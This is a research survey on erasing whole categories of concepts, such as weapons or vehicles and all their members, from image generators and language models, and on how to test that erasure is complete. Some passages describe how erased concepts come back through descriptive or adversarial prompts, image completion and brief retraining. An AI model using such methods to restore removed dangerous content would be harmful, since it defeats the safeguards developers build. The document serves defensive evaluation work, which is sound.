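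In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) edited models to reassign 164 subjects to new categories, including kinds of animal and vehicle, and tested whether each subject took on the properties of its new category. For example, a cobra reclassified as a dog should bark. The editing method ROME got Llama 2 7B to accept the new category in 78 percent of cases, but the model got only 43 percent of the changed properties right. With fine-tuning, it accepted the new category in 98 percent of cases but got only 23 percent of the changed properties right, no better than guessing. People given the same task got 86 percent of the changed properties right.

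Even when simply told in the prompt to imagine the new category, the model got only 47 percent of the changed properties right, so weak editing can't be the whole explanation. Much of the gap may come from an older, small model's difficulty with the inference itself, and a current model might do much better.

Later work tries to make edits spread to related facts or to test them more strictly. *ConKE* (2024) adds more general and more specific versions of a fact to the edit. *ThinkEval* (2025) adapts deep unlearning to editing by requiring that nobody can deduce the old fact from the remaining ones within a chosen number of steps.

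### From family trees to taxonomies

No published study appears to have applied deep unlearning to a taxonomy of categories and members. The main experiments use relatives, fictional characters and encyclopedic facts. GONE comes closest because its second set of facts comes from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge that includes "is a" relations. These facts were harder to remove than the Wikidata ones, and gradient ascent and NPO had limited effect. Dahal and colleagues suggest that such knowledge is more deeply embedded in the model. Another possible explanation is that these facts may be more common in the training text, as the OLMo experiments described earlier found frequent facts harder to remove. This part of the benchmark has no multi-step questions because everyday relations often have several correct answers.

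Wu and colleagues' definition would work for a taxonomy only from the general to the specific. If x is a kind of A, and everything in A has property P, then x has P. To remove "a bicycle can carry a person", the developer must therefore also remove "a bicycle is a vehicle" or "vehicles can carry people". But no number of examples strictly implies a general statement, so a model could lose "vehicles can carry people", keep the same fact about each kind of vehicle, and still meet the definition. The judge used by Wei and colleagues could detect that the general statement can be inferred from the remaining facts, but preventing this might mean removing facts about dozens of kinds of vehicle.

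Inheritance also restores only what the members of a category share. A model can't work out how a bicycle's gears are arranged from the fact that a bicycle is a vehicle. Deduction is therefore unlikely to explain why image generators still drew bicycles after an edit removed "vehicle", since those models had probably never lost the concept of a bicycle. Deduction becomes a concern once a developer has removed the members too, especially if the dangerous knowledge about a member follows from general knowledge that the model has to keep.

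## Methods that erase a category together with its members

Erasing the word "vehicle" from a model leaves the concept of a bicycle intact, so a developer who wants to remove the whole category has to erase its members too. Researchers have done this by looking up members while the model runs, erasing a list of members in groups, and building a separate eraser for each member.

### Looking members up in the prompt

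Semantic Surgery subtracts the unwanted concept from the prompt's vectors. If c stands for those vectors, the edited version is

c̃ = c − α Σ wₖ(E(tₖ) − E(∅))

E is the text encoder and ∅ is an empty prompt. The tₖ are the terms in the prompt that the method links to the target, the weights wₖ add up to 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The original method chooses the terms tₖ by text similarity alone, so it can miss members such as "poodle".

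Dai and colleagues keep this formula but choose the terms with a taxonomy, in a method called Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery (HGSS). HGSS first compares each term with the target's name and accepts an exact match, a partial match, or a phrase with the name as its main noun. If that fails, it looks up the term and the target in WordNet and follows the "kind of" links for up to 12 steps. "Poodle" lies below "mammal", so it is included in the edit at full weight. A term above the target, such as "flower" when the target is "rose", must first pass a similarity test, because most flowers aren't roses. For activities, the search also covers related verbs and nouns. For terms that WordNet doesn't cover, such as brand names and artistic styles, HGSS uses only text similarity.

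Following WordNet without restrictions would produce many false matches. Almost everything has an ancestor such as "object", which would make "car" and "apple" relatives, so HGSS ignores very general entries. Compound nouns can also cause false matches. In "a baseball bat on the kitchen counter", the main noun "bat" is also the name of a mammal. HGSS erases the main noun of a compound only if the whole compound falls under the target, so it keeps the baseball bat when erasing mammals. This rule needs the full compound. If a prompt describes a player swinging "a bat", HGSS could presumably still erase the bat as a mammal.

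A second part of HGSS stops a removed object's adjectives from moving to other objects. It adjusts the prompt vectors three times early in denoising so that each remaining noun keeps its own adjectives. The table shows what each part contributes on SEE, the benchmark that erases a category and then prompts for its members.

| Version | Members of an erased category | Variants of an erased object | Concepts to keep |
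|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Surgery | 29.5% | 25.3% | 31.2% |
| With taxonomy lookup only | 12.2% | 9.9% | 21.4% |
| With adjective step only | 29.4% | 24.7% | 31.3% |
| HGSS (both) | 10.0% | 8.1% | 30.0% |

HGSS is a large improvement over the older weight edits, which left members recognisable in 81 to 84 percent of images. Nearly all of its gain over Semantic Surgery comes from the lookup. The lookup lowered the score on concepts meant to be kept by ten points, and the adjective step restored almost nine of them.

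HGSS worked best on animals, where 2 percent of images still showed the category after erasure, compared with 6 percent for vehicles. It did worst on indoor objects (25 percent) and kitchen objects (19 percent). Dai and colleagues attribute this to the many compound nouns in those two categories, to which HGSS applies the cautious "baseball bat" rule. Another likely cause is that the taxonomy doesn't link "fork" to "kitchen". However, it should also lack such links for "electronic", which isn't a noun, yet only 2 percent of images still showed that category.

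HGSS scored 30 percent on concepts to keep, while the older edits all scored above 50 percent. Dai and colleagues built this part of the test differently for their own runs, and they warn against comparing the two sets of scores. They don't give the unedited model's score on their version, so the size of the damage is unknown. This also affects how to read the main result, since a method that spoiled most pictures would leave few recognisable vehicles. On UnlearnCanvas, a separate benchmark with 20 kinds of object, HGSS still produced the other objects correctly 94.6 percent of the time, which suggests the low SEE score is at least partly a product of the test.

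*GrOCE* replaces the taxonomy with a graph that it builds from the text encoder's own vectors. It links words whose vectors are similar enough, then spreads a score from the target along the links for up to two steps. The eight highest-scoring words join the target in a cluster. GrOCE then deletes prompt words that are strongly associated with the cluster. For "bear", the cluster includes "grizzly" and "panda".

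Using similarity requires no dictionary, but it doesn't distinguish a concept's members from its neighbours or its parent. Erasing "grizzly" could therefore remove "bear" as well. A cluster of eight also seems small for a category like "vehicle".

### Erasing listed members in groups

According to *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, anyone who runs the model can switch off an edit to the prompt. An edit to the model's weights is harder to undo, but the developer has to list the category's members beforehand, and long lists damage the model. In tests reported in *DyME*, the unedited model correctly drew the concepts it was meant to keep 91 percent of the time. This fell to 78 percent after MACE, a weight-editing method, erased five kinds of animal and object, and to 15 percent after it erased twenty.

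One reason is the loss of shared features described earlier, as when erasing many celebrities made the model worse at drawing any person. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* introduces SuPLoRA to prevent this. The method builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds two small matrices to a weight matrix W. For an input h, the layer's output becomes

Wh + ABh

B compresses the input to five numbers, and A turns them into a change in the output. Earlier methods such as MACE train one such adapter for each concept. SuPLoRA trains one for each category, so nine birds, including the jay and the macaw, share an adapter. As in MACE, the training stops a bird's name from affecting the part of the picture that shows the bird, while the rest of the picture gets ordinary denoising training.

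To protect the category, the developer takes the text vectors for descriptions of "bird" and finds the main directions they occupy. The developer then chooses a B at right angles to those directions, freezes it, and trains only A. For any input h along the bird directions, Bh is zero, so ABh is also zero, however training changes A.

Suppose the first coordinate of an input encodes "bird" and the second encodes what distinguishes a jay, so "bird" is (1, 0) and "jay" is (1, 1). B uses only the second coordinate, returning 0 for "bird" and 1 for "jay", so A can change the jay without changing birds in general. A robin at (1, 0.2) gets a fifth of the jay's change. An unlisted bird therefore changes only to the extent that it shares something with the listed birds besides being a bird.

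SuPLoRA thus protects what a developer who wants no birds would need to remove. In the paper's test, for example, the 100 objects that the model should keep include the hummingbird and the toucan. The test also erases the dalmatian but keeps the beagle. To erase all birds, a developer could list every species and protect "animal" instead of "bird", but the paper doesn't try this.

The main experiment erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four terms for sexual content from Stable Diffusion v1.4. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased and kept concepts afterwards. The last column shows how well pictures of the categories themselves, such as "bird" and "person", match their prompts.

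| Method | Erased celebrities | Erased objects | Kept celebrities | Kept objects | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 7.6% | 22.05 |
| SPM | 10.0% | 65.0% | 78.5% | 63.5% | 26.00 |
| MACE | 6.3% | 9.2% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 25.51 |
| SuPLoRA | 7.5% | 4.2% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 26.09 |

SuPLoRA has the best balance, but it still does a lot of damage to other concepts, and the damage grows as more concepts are erased. Before the edit, the classifier recognised about 97 percent of objects and 87 percent of celebrities. SuPLoRA kept 93 percent of the other objects after ten were erased and 83 percent after twenty. Erasing twenty celebrities as well reduced this to 74 percent. MACE scored 51 percent here after 64 erasures but only 15 percent after twenty in *DyME*, so the damage depends heavily on the concepts and the set-up.

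The evidence for the right-angle idea is weak. With an ordinary adapter, the category score was 25.19. Freezing a random B raised it to 26.08, and choosing B at right angles to the category raised it only to 26.21. The prompt vectors in this model have 768 dimensions, so five random directions capture on average only 5/768, or 0.7 percent, of any vector's squared length. A random B is therefore already nearly at right angles to "bird", which may explain why it does almost as well.

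Grouping the concepts mainly saves space. It cut the adapters' size from 28.5 to 7.1 megabytes, while recognition of the erased concepts hardly changed (5.8 percent with groups and 6.0 percent without). Eight of the 30 objects were alone in their group, so the experiment tested sharing on only the other 22.

### One eraser for each member

*DyME* avoids the damage from long lists by training a separate adapter to erase each member and switching on only those relevant to the prompt. A request for Mickey Mouse activates one adapter, while a request for a Disney character activates the adapters for all the Disney characters on the list.

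Adapters for similar concepts tend to interfere with one another, so the training penalises overlap between the changes they make. In a test that erased two concepts at once, at least one of them still appeared in 2 percent of images with this penalty and in 40 percent without it. (One of the two penalty terms has the wrong sign as printed, since minimising it would increase the overlap. This is presumably a misprint.)

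The paper's benchmark, ErasureBench-H, contains 300 characters in 73 series and 27 brands. It works in the opposite direction to SEE, because the prompts name the series or brand and a classifier checks whether any of its characters appear. The table gives the percentage of images in which at least one character appears. SalUn retrains the weights most closely involved in producing the target.

| Target | Unedited | DyME | MACE | SPM | SalUn |
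|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single character | 72.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 27.0 | 8.5 |
| Small series | 90.5 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 43.0 | 25.5 |
| Medium series | 93.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 52.5 | 22.0 |
| Large series | 95.5 | 17.5 | 5.0 | 67.5 | 44.5 |
| Small brand | 86.5 | 6.5 | 13.0 | 43.0 | 37.5 |
| Medium brand | 90.0 | 24.5 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 30.5 |
| Large brand | 92.0 | 51.0 | 4.5 | 60.5 | 49.0 |

DyME works well for categories up to the size of a small brand, but when the target is a large brand, one of its characters still appears in half of the images. This may be because DyME averages the predictions that the active adapters make for the next denoising step. The largest target covers 62 characters, so if the adapters don't overlap, each one acts at only 1/62 of its normal strength. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

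MACE removed far more of the large brands than DyME did, but the paper ranks DyME first at every level. The ranking combines removal with a score for keeping other concepts. For large brands, that score is close to meaningless, because an image counts as kept only if the classifier's top five predictions all belong to the right brand, and only 7.5 percent of the unedited model's images meet that standard. DyME also scores 7.5 percent, and MACE scores 2.5 percent. A developer who mainly wants to remove the characters would prefer MACE for large brands.

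The appendix doesn't specify which terms the researchers gave the other methods to erase at these levels. The results, including MACE's low figures, could therefore measure either how much erasing only the name "Disney" affects the brand's characters or how well each method erases a long list containing every character.

DyME's scores for kept concepts match the unedited model's exactly, because no adapter is active when a prompt contains no target. This assumes that the system always activates the right adapters. That was easy in the experiments because the prompts followed a fixed template and named the target. A real system would need something like HGSS's lookup to identify which members a prompt refers to.

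### Whether damage to similar concepts is unavoidable

In the EraseBench tests described earlier, most methods damaged the model's images of objects that look similar to the erased one. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that no erasure method can entirely avoid such damage when concepts overlap inside the model.

They treat a concept as a region of activation space, made up of the activations for every prompt whose picture shows that concept. The overlap κ is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy, after widening all regions by a small radius. Suppose that after the edit, no prompt produces the target with a probability above ε. Let γ be an upper limit on how far, on average, the edit moves the activations for other concepts. The theorem is

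γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

L limits how much the probability of drawing a concept can change for each unit the activation moves. A prompt that always produced a horse must now do so with a probability of at most ε, so its activation has to move by at least (1 − ε)/L. Prompts for other concepts in the shared part of the region move with it. If they make up at least a share κ of all other prompts, the average movement across all other prompts is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

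Wang and colleagues estimated L by changing prompts and comparing how much the activations and the pictures changed. Their highest estimate was about 0.174, which means that with ε = 0.05 the target's activations must move by about 5.5 units. Other concepts must then move by an average of at least 4.4 units when "horse" is erased (κ = 0.81) and 1.5 units when "castle" is erased (κ = 0.27). In practice, six methods for erasing "horse" moved its activations by about 6 to 16 units, and all six moved related animals further than unrelated things.

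The proof relies on some doubtful assumptions. Its last step uses the share of other concepts' prompts that fall in the overlap with the target, which the proof assumes is at least κ, the share of the target's region that lies in that overlap. For "dog", κ is 0.89, and the overlap was measured with five neighbours. Those five make up only 8 percent of the other concepts on the paper's list of 65, so no more than 8 percent of the other prompts could fall in the overlap.

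The proof also assumes that an edit moves nearby activations by similar amounts. An edit that takes the prompt as input doesn't have to satisfy this assumption. DyME can change a prompt for a horse and leave a very similar prompt for a donkey untouched. But to meet the theorem's standard of removal, it would also have to detect that "a jockey at the racetrack" implies a horse.

Finally, the theorem doesn't show that moving an activation must damage the picture. L sets a maximum on how much a picture changes when its activation moves, but no minimum, so the donkey's activation could move without the donkey disappearing. The theorem gives a good reason to expect side effects from edits that act on shared activations, but it doesn't prove that the model must lose any particular neighbour.

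### When the neighbours are members

Wang and colleagues also tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Averaged over five targets, no method both removed the target from more than 90 percent of images and kept more than 80 percent of its neighbours. TRUST, which retrains only the neurons linked to the target, came fairly close, removing the target from 94 percent of images and keeping 76 percent of its neighbours.

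But many of these neighbours are members of the target category. The neighbours of "dog" are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, and all the neighbours of "snake", "fish" and "tree" are kinds of snake, fish and tree. The paper counts the loss of these members as damage, but a developer who wants the whole category gone would count it as success. For that developer, the neighbour score measures how often members of the category survive the erasure.

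The table compares ESD with STEREO, a method that searches for prompts that bring the target back and then trains the model against them. "Name" is the percentage of images that still show the target when the prompt names it. The other columns give each score as a percentage of its value before the edit.

| Erased | ESD: name | ESD: members | ESD: unrelated | STEREO: name | STEREO: members | STEREO: unrelated |
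|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 25.0 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 64.0 |
| Snake | 2.1 | 81.3 | 98.1 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 96.0 |
| Fish | 5.5 | 79.2 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 38.4 |
| Tree | 60.3 | 82.4 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 | 32.0 |

The snake results include a measurement of the erased name itself, which SEE lacks. ESD almost completely stopped the model from producing a recognised snake for the word "snake", but cobras, pythons and five other kinds kept 81 percent of their score. Members can therefore survive an edit that works on the category's name. The comparison is less exact because the classifier must choose one label from a list that includes both "snake" and "cobra". A cobra drawn for "snake" counts as a successful erasure, and a plain snake drawn for "cobra" counts as a lost member.

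STEREO is the better of the two at removing whole categories, though it also looks like the most damaging method in the paper. When erasing "snake", it removed three quarters of the members and left unrelated concepts almost intact. It badly damaged unrelated concepts when erasing "fish" and "tree". The unrelated concepts tested were very distant ones, such as cactus and melon, so they can't show whether erasing "snake" also damages nearby concepts such as "lizard".

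Some of the scores are also hard to reconcile. After STEREO erased "dog", the unrelated concepts reportedly kept 64 percent of their original score, yet the combined score for related and unrelated concepts fell to 6 percent of its original level. Both can be true only if the classifier had recognised the unrelated concepts in at most about a third of the original images, which seems unlikely.

Some evidence also comes from newer image generators. On SDXL, erasing "dog" with ESD left 77 percent of its neighbours intact. On Flux, erasing "dog", "cat" and "castle" with ESD left only 36 to 41 percent of their neighbours intact, but at least 95 percent of unrelated concepts. If the neighbours of "dog" were again breeds of dog, ESD removed many more members of the category on Flux than on the older models.

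The theorem doesn't rule out clean removal of a category, because it counts only overlap with concepts outside the category as damage. That overlap may be small for dogs. The researchers also considered the fox, coyote, jackal and hyena as possible neighbours, but none was close enough to qualify. Horses are harder to remove cleanly because donkeys overlap with 41 percent of the sampled horse activations, zebras with 30 percent and mules with 22 percent. An edit that removes every horse is therefore likely to disturb the model's concepts of those animals.

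Wang and colleagues didn't test a category as broad as "vehicle", and they list harmful content among the things still to be tested. Nobody appears to have measured the relevant overlap for "weapon", which would be with objects such as kitchen knives and tools.

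## Testing whether every member of a category is gone

To show that a model has lost "weapon" and everything under it, a developer has to decide what counts as a weapon, list the kinds, write prompts for each one, and measure how often each appears before and after the removal. The same measurements on related concepts, such as tools, show what else the model has lost. SEE does most of this, but only for everyday objects.

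### Deciding what belongs to the category

A test must first define which concepts belong to the category, because this determines whether losing a concept counts as success or damage. Wang and colleagues, for example, counted lost dog breeds as damage. They chose neighbours whose average activations were close to the target's, but closeness can't distinguish members of a category from concepts that are merely similar, since foals and donkeys are both close to "horse" but only foals are horses.

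Peleg and colleagues point out that in language models, the retain set also determines which instances the removal covers. If it includes questions about medieval swords, the developer must either take those questions out or stop claiming that the removal covers swords.

Some members also belong to a category that the model should keep. A knife is both a weapon and a kitchen tool, so if a model still draws knives after weapons are removed, this could count as either a failure or a success. The developer can test both roles with prompts such as "a soldier holding a knife" and "a knife on a chopping board", counting the soldier's knife as a weapon to remove and the cook's as a tool to keep, or can report knives separately. The developer should choose before seeing any results, because taking a surviving member out of the category afterwards would improve the score without changing the model.

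### Where the list of members comes from

WordNet is the most common source for lists of a category's members. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) uses it to group the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under broader ones such as "feline", "mammal" and "animal". But WordNet leaves out many names that matter for removal, such as brands and artistic styles. Prompts that use its words can also be ambiguous. WordNet has separate entries for the archer's bow and the ribbon, but the prompt "a bow" could mean either, so "an archer's bow" is safer.

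Dataset labels are convenient because classifiers trained on them already exist, but the lists are short. The COCO labels in SEE include eight vehicles but not trams, tractors or sledges. ErasureBench-H, which groups characters by series and brand, likewise can't test characters it omits.

A language model can write a list of members for any category, including ones that no database covers. Published methods mostly use language models for the easier task of naming the parent category of some given members, as in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* and *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*. A removal test needs every member of a given category, and the model's list doesn't show which members are missing. The model may also have the taxonomy wrong. *The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) found that many open language models don't know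 even well-established biological taxonomies.

Comparing two lists gives a rough estimate of how many members are missing from both. Suppose one list has 40 kinds of weapon, another has 50, and 25 appear on both. The longer list then includes 62.5 percent of the kinds on the shorter one. If the lists are independent, it should also include about 62.5 percent of all kinds, which puts the total at about 80. Together the lists contain 65 kinds, so about 15 are on neither. In practice, well-known members tend to appear on both lists, so the number missing is probably larger.

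The test should also use a different list from the one the removal method used. HGSS, for example, relies on WordNet, so a test based on WordNet would leave out the weapons that HGSS is most likely to miss.

### Prompts for each member

A prompt can ask for a member without naming it. *EMMA*, which covers 79 everyday objects as well as celebrities, styles, logos and unsafe content, also uses synonyms and descriptions, such as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail" for a dog. ChatGPT wrote these prompts, and people checked that they fit the concepts.

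The table shows results for objects in Stable Diffusion v1.4. The "unedited" column gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the object before any edit. The other columns give leak rates, calculated from the benchmark's scores.

| Prompt | Unedited | UCE | ESD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94% | 18% | 11% | 1% |
| Synonym or nickname | 59% | 34% | 30% | 16% |
| Short description | 71% | 31% | 46% | 33% |
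| Long description | 77% | 34% | 50% | 38% |

MACE almost stopped the model from drawing an object when the prompt named it, but long descriptions still produced the object 38 percent as often as before. These edits targeted the objects directly, so the table doesn't show whether removing a category removes its members. A test of that should still include descriptions of each member, because a model that no longer draws a pistol when the prompt names it may still draw one when the prompt describes it.

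The celebrity results show why the developer also has to test the model before the removal. Short descriptions failed to produce the erased celebrity at least 97 percent of the time after each of the UCE, ESD and MACE edits, but they had already failed 96 percent of the time in the unedited model. The test could therefore show almost no effect from the edits.

Saha and colleagues used the same prompts and the same random starting noise for both models. This makes the comparison more precise, because the noise can't explain a difference in the results.

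### Leak rates for a whole category

In symbols, the leak rate of a concept c is

L(c) = a(c) / b(c)

where b(c) is the share of outputs that show the concept before the removal and a(c) the share afterwards. The rate can exceed 100 percent if the concept appears more often than before.

All the numbers in the next table are invented. The leaves are the members with nothing below them on the list.

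| Concept | Position | Before | After | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Category | 0.90 | 0.05 | 6% |
| Firearm | Middle level | 0.90 | 0.45 | 50% |
| Blade | Middle level | 0.90 | 0.54 | 60% |
| Pistol | Leaf | 0.94 | 0.80 | 85% |
| Rifle | Leaf | 0.95 | 0.76 | 80% |
| Sword | Leaf | 0.96 | 0.88 | 92% |
| Dagger | Leaf | 0.90 | 0.81 | 90% |

A developer who tested only the word "weapon" would report that the removal was 94 percent effective. But the mean leak rate across specific weapons is 87 percent, and the highest, for the sword, is 92 percent. For a dangerous category, the highest leak rate matters more than the mean because a user needs only one weapon that the removal missed.

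The profile by depth is the mean leak rate at each level, here 6, 55 and 87 percent. This steep rise suggests that the edit acts mainly on the category's name and on concepts close to it. If every level leaked at about 50 percent, it would be more likely that the edit reaches the whole category but is too weak.

The mean over leaves depends on how finely the list divides each branch. If the list has twenty kinds of sword and one pistol, the mean mostly reflects the swords. Averaging within each branch first, then across branches, avoids this.

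Leak rates are also unreliable for concepts that the original model rarely produced. If a halberd appeared in three of 60 images before the removal and two afterwards, its leak rate is 67 percent, but one more or one fewer image afterwards would change that by 33 percentage points. *EMMA* avoided the problem for celebrities by leaving out those the original model couldn't draw reliably. A developer who does the same should list the excluded members as untested, because the model might still produce them with a better prompt.

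Collateral damage on a concept that should survive is 1 − a/b. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the score for the kitchen knife falls from 0.90 to 0.63 and the score for the hammer falls from 0.80 to 0.76. The collateral damage is 30 percent for the kitchen knife and 5 percent for the hammer.

The choice of concepts to keep affects the result as much as the choice of members. In *EMMA*, MACE reduced recognition of randomly chosen objects by 3 percent and of objects similar to the target by 16 percent. The test should therefore focus on the category's siblings (concepts that share its parent) and include some distant concepts for comparison.

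Peleg and colleagues test language models with 16 tiers of questions at increasing distance from the removed topic. They also include questions that resemble the removed ones only in form. One example is how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres, which mirrors the question about when the Challenger broke apart. After gradient ascent with a retain set, accuracy on these questions fell from 36 to 6 percent, which a test of neighbouring topics alone would have missed.

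### How many outputs to sample

If a concept has a true rate p, the chance of seeing it in none of n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with no hits at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A developer who sees no pistols in 60 images can rule out a rate above 4.9 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not a rate of 3 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 images for each member of the category.

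Sampling error also affects which leaf looks worst. If each figure in the invented example is based on 60 images, the sword's leak rate of 92 percent has a margin of about ten percentage points, so the dagger could easily be worse. With a longer list, the highest measured rate will usually overstate that member's true rate. If 50 members all had a true rate of 80 percent, the highest measured rate would typically be about 90 percent by luck alone. Testing the worst few members again with new images corrects this.

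Testing a language model with only one answer per question can miss leaks. *Leak@k* (2025) tested 400 questions about facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten. When the model always chose its most likely next token, 81 percent of the questions leaked nothing. When it sampled its answers at random, as deployed chatbots usually do, the average leakage score on those same questions rose from 0 to 0.107. This increase was not visible in the average over all 400 questions, which hardly changed. Such leaks matter when a question is asked repeatedly, because a fact with a 10 percent chance of appearing in each answer has an 88 percent chance of appearing at least once in 20 answers.

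Random sampling can also support a claim about untested members. Suppose a list has 2,000 kinds of weapon, and 60 picked at random all pass. With 95 percent confidence, at most about 5 percent of the list would fail, which could still be 100 kinds. The inference doesn't work if the developer picked the 60 most familiar weapons, and it doesn't cover weapons missing from the list.

### How judges err

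Most tests use another model to decide what an image or answer contains, and the question format affects the mistakes that model makes. A forced-choice classifier such as CLIP needs a "none of these" option so that it can reject a ruined picture. Yes-or-no questions already let the model reject one, but they suggest an answer by naming the concept, so the developer should ask the same questions about images known to contain no weapon.

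Multiple-choice questions raise the hit rate through lucky guesses. Tan and colleagues wrote roughly a million four-option questions whose wrong options closely resembled the right one. Several models identified animal species correctly only about 27 percent of the time, when random guessing would give 25 percent. A 27 percent hit rate from such a judge after a removal might therefore mean the concept is almost completely gone. Free-form answers make lucky guesses much rarer, but the developer then has to decide whether "gun" counts as recognising a pistol.

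Judges can also recognise a member but get its category wrong. Tan and colleagues asked models to classify each image at every level of a taxonomy. For man-made objects in ImageNet, GPT-4o named the most specific class correctly for 86 percent of images but got every level right for only 28 percent. OpenCLIP, a model of the same type as SEE's main judge, scored 84 and 9 percent. One mistake at any level counted as a failure to get every level right, so accuracy at each level was higher than the 28 and 9 percent figures suggest. Newer models may do better.

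The safest approach is to ask the judge whether each image shows a pistol and, separately, whether it shows any weapon. If the image shows a pistol, it also shows a weapon, because the taxonomy classifies pistols as weapons. The second question catches cases where a prompt for a pistol now produces a rifle.

When a judge's error rates are known, a developer can correct for them. Let s be the share of weapon images that the judge recognises and f the share of other images that it wrongly labels as weapons. The corrected rate is

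(measured rate − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which comes from medical screening, and estimates s and f from examples that people have labelled. If s is 95 percent and f is 4 percent in the invented example, the formula lowers the rate for "weapon" after the removal from 5 to 1.1 percent, and its leak rate from 6 to about 1 percent. The pistol's leak rate barely changes, from 85 to 84 percent. False alarms therefore distort the results most when a removal has nearly worked.

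The correction needs enough labelled examples. In Lee and colleagues' worked example, with a measured rate of 30 percent and a fairly poor judge, about 200 labels narrow the confidence interval to ten percentage points. If the true rate is close to zero, most of the uncertainty about the judge comes from its false alarms, so people should mainly label images without the concept.

Before-and-after comparisons are also difficult because an edited model may produce distorted pictures that the judge mislabels more often than the original model's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends estimating the judge's accuracy on each model separately, rather than assuming the same error rates for both, and reporting the difference. When two models score almost the same, even a small leftover bias can make the wrong one look better.

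### Automated tests

Writing lists and prompts by hand is slow, so some tests use a language model instead. *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (Yeats, Hannan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that asks a language model three times for ten concepts near the target and merges the answers. The language model then ranks the merged list by closeness to the target three times, with the list in a different starting order each time. The tool keeps the ten concepts with the best average rank and measures how much the edit changed the pictures of each one.

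When the target was a Formula 1 car, concepts ranked closer to it tended to change more, and rankings from more capable language models matched the damage better. A developer could therefore use such a ranking to choose which siblings to test. The tool also writes prompts that suggest the target without naming it, and some of these brought back concepts that the plain name no longer produced.

The tool's list doesn't separate members of a category from related concepts. A request for concepts near "weapon" could return both "pistol" and "shield". Ten entries are also far too few for a broad category. Asking the language model for kinds of weapon, and repeating the request until new answers become rare, would work better, but the list would still include only the members that the model produces.

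Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, combine removal and preservation in a single score called EraseEval. It has four parts, each between 0 and 1:

- how closely a caption of the edited model's picture matches a caption of the original's when the prompt names the target
- how similar the two models' pictures are when the prompt only implies the target
- how well pictures for ordinary prompts still match those prompts
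- how realistic those ordinary pictures still are

An image scores zero on either of the first two parts if the target is still visible. GPT-4o also writes most of the prompts that imply the target. The test keeps only the prompts that made the original model draw the target, so it already includes the "before" measurement.

The overall EraseEval score is the fourth root of the four parts multiplied together, so one very bad result lowers it sharply even if the others are good. For example, a method called SDD scored 0.94, 0.56, 0.37 and 0 on objects. The ordinary average would be 0.47, but its EraseEval score is 0. Receler scored highest, with 0.88.

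Fuchi and Takagi tested 11 methods on 18 concepts. Apart from SDD, nearly every method scored close to 1 for realism and for matching ordinary prompts, which is a reason to test siblings rather than rely on general image quality. Most methods did much worse on prompts that only implied the target. All the methods easily removed the tench, gas pump and golf ball, which come from a set that many earlier studies used, but many failed on the cat, dog or frog. A category test that included only easy members would likewise overstate how well a method works.

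EraseEval counts a target as visible only if both a captioning model and a separate detector find it. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. If each independently detects 90 percent of pistols, both detect only 81 percent. For dangerous categories, it would be safer to flag an image when either one detects a weapon, and then have a person check it.

The test generates only five images per prompt, to save money. Even if none of the five shows the removed concept, the model could still produce it up to 45 percent of the time. A failure on any of the test's four parts does show up in the overall score, but each part is an average over concepts, so the score can still miss a single member that survived.

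### What the model still holds

A model may still contain a member that no longer appears in its output. Lu and colleagues argue that no single test can show whether it does, because a removal method can pass one test and fail another. They searched for inputs that bring the concept back. They also gave edited models a picture with part of the target missing, or one that the original model had started generating, and checked whether the edited models completed it. Finally, they varied the noise during generation, which lets a model produce pictures that it normally wouldn't.

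RECE, for example, resisted adversarial prompts fairly well but often completed a picture that the original model had started. STEREO resisted most of the tests but completed more of these pictures when the original model had generated more of each one. Models edited by gradient ascent rarely produced the removed concept on most tests.

Some of these results are hard to interpret. A picture started by the original model already contains information about the target, so finishing it takes less knowledge than drawing it from scratch. The noise test also runs several times and keeps the image that best matches the target, which gives it more chances than an ordinary prompt. Running each test on a model that never learned the concept would show how well a model can do without any stored knowledge of it.

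These experiments tested for the concept that the edit had targeted. To test a category, a developer would have to run them separately for each member, starting with the members that ordinary prompts no longer produce. If the prompt "sword" still produces a sword, no further test is needed to show that swords remain in the model.

A developer can test for the category as a whole by training a probe to detect "weapon" from texts about pistols and rifles, then trying it on texts about swords. If the probe succeeds, the model still represents swords in a way that links them to other weapons. If it fails, the model may still contain the information in a form that this probe can't detect. The texts should describe the weapons without naming them, because the activations of any model that has just processed the word "sword" will reflect that word.

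### Whether brief retraining brings a concept back

Another test is to train the edited model a little further and check whether the concept returns. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) did this to models edited with UCE and ESD, and the erased concepts often came back in recognisable form. Liu and Zhang conclude that such edits suppress a concept without eliminating it.

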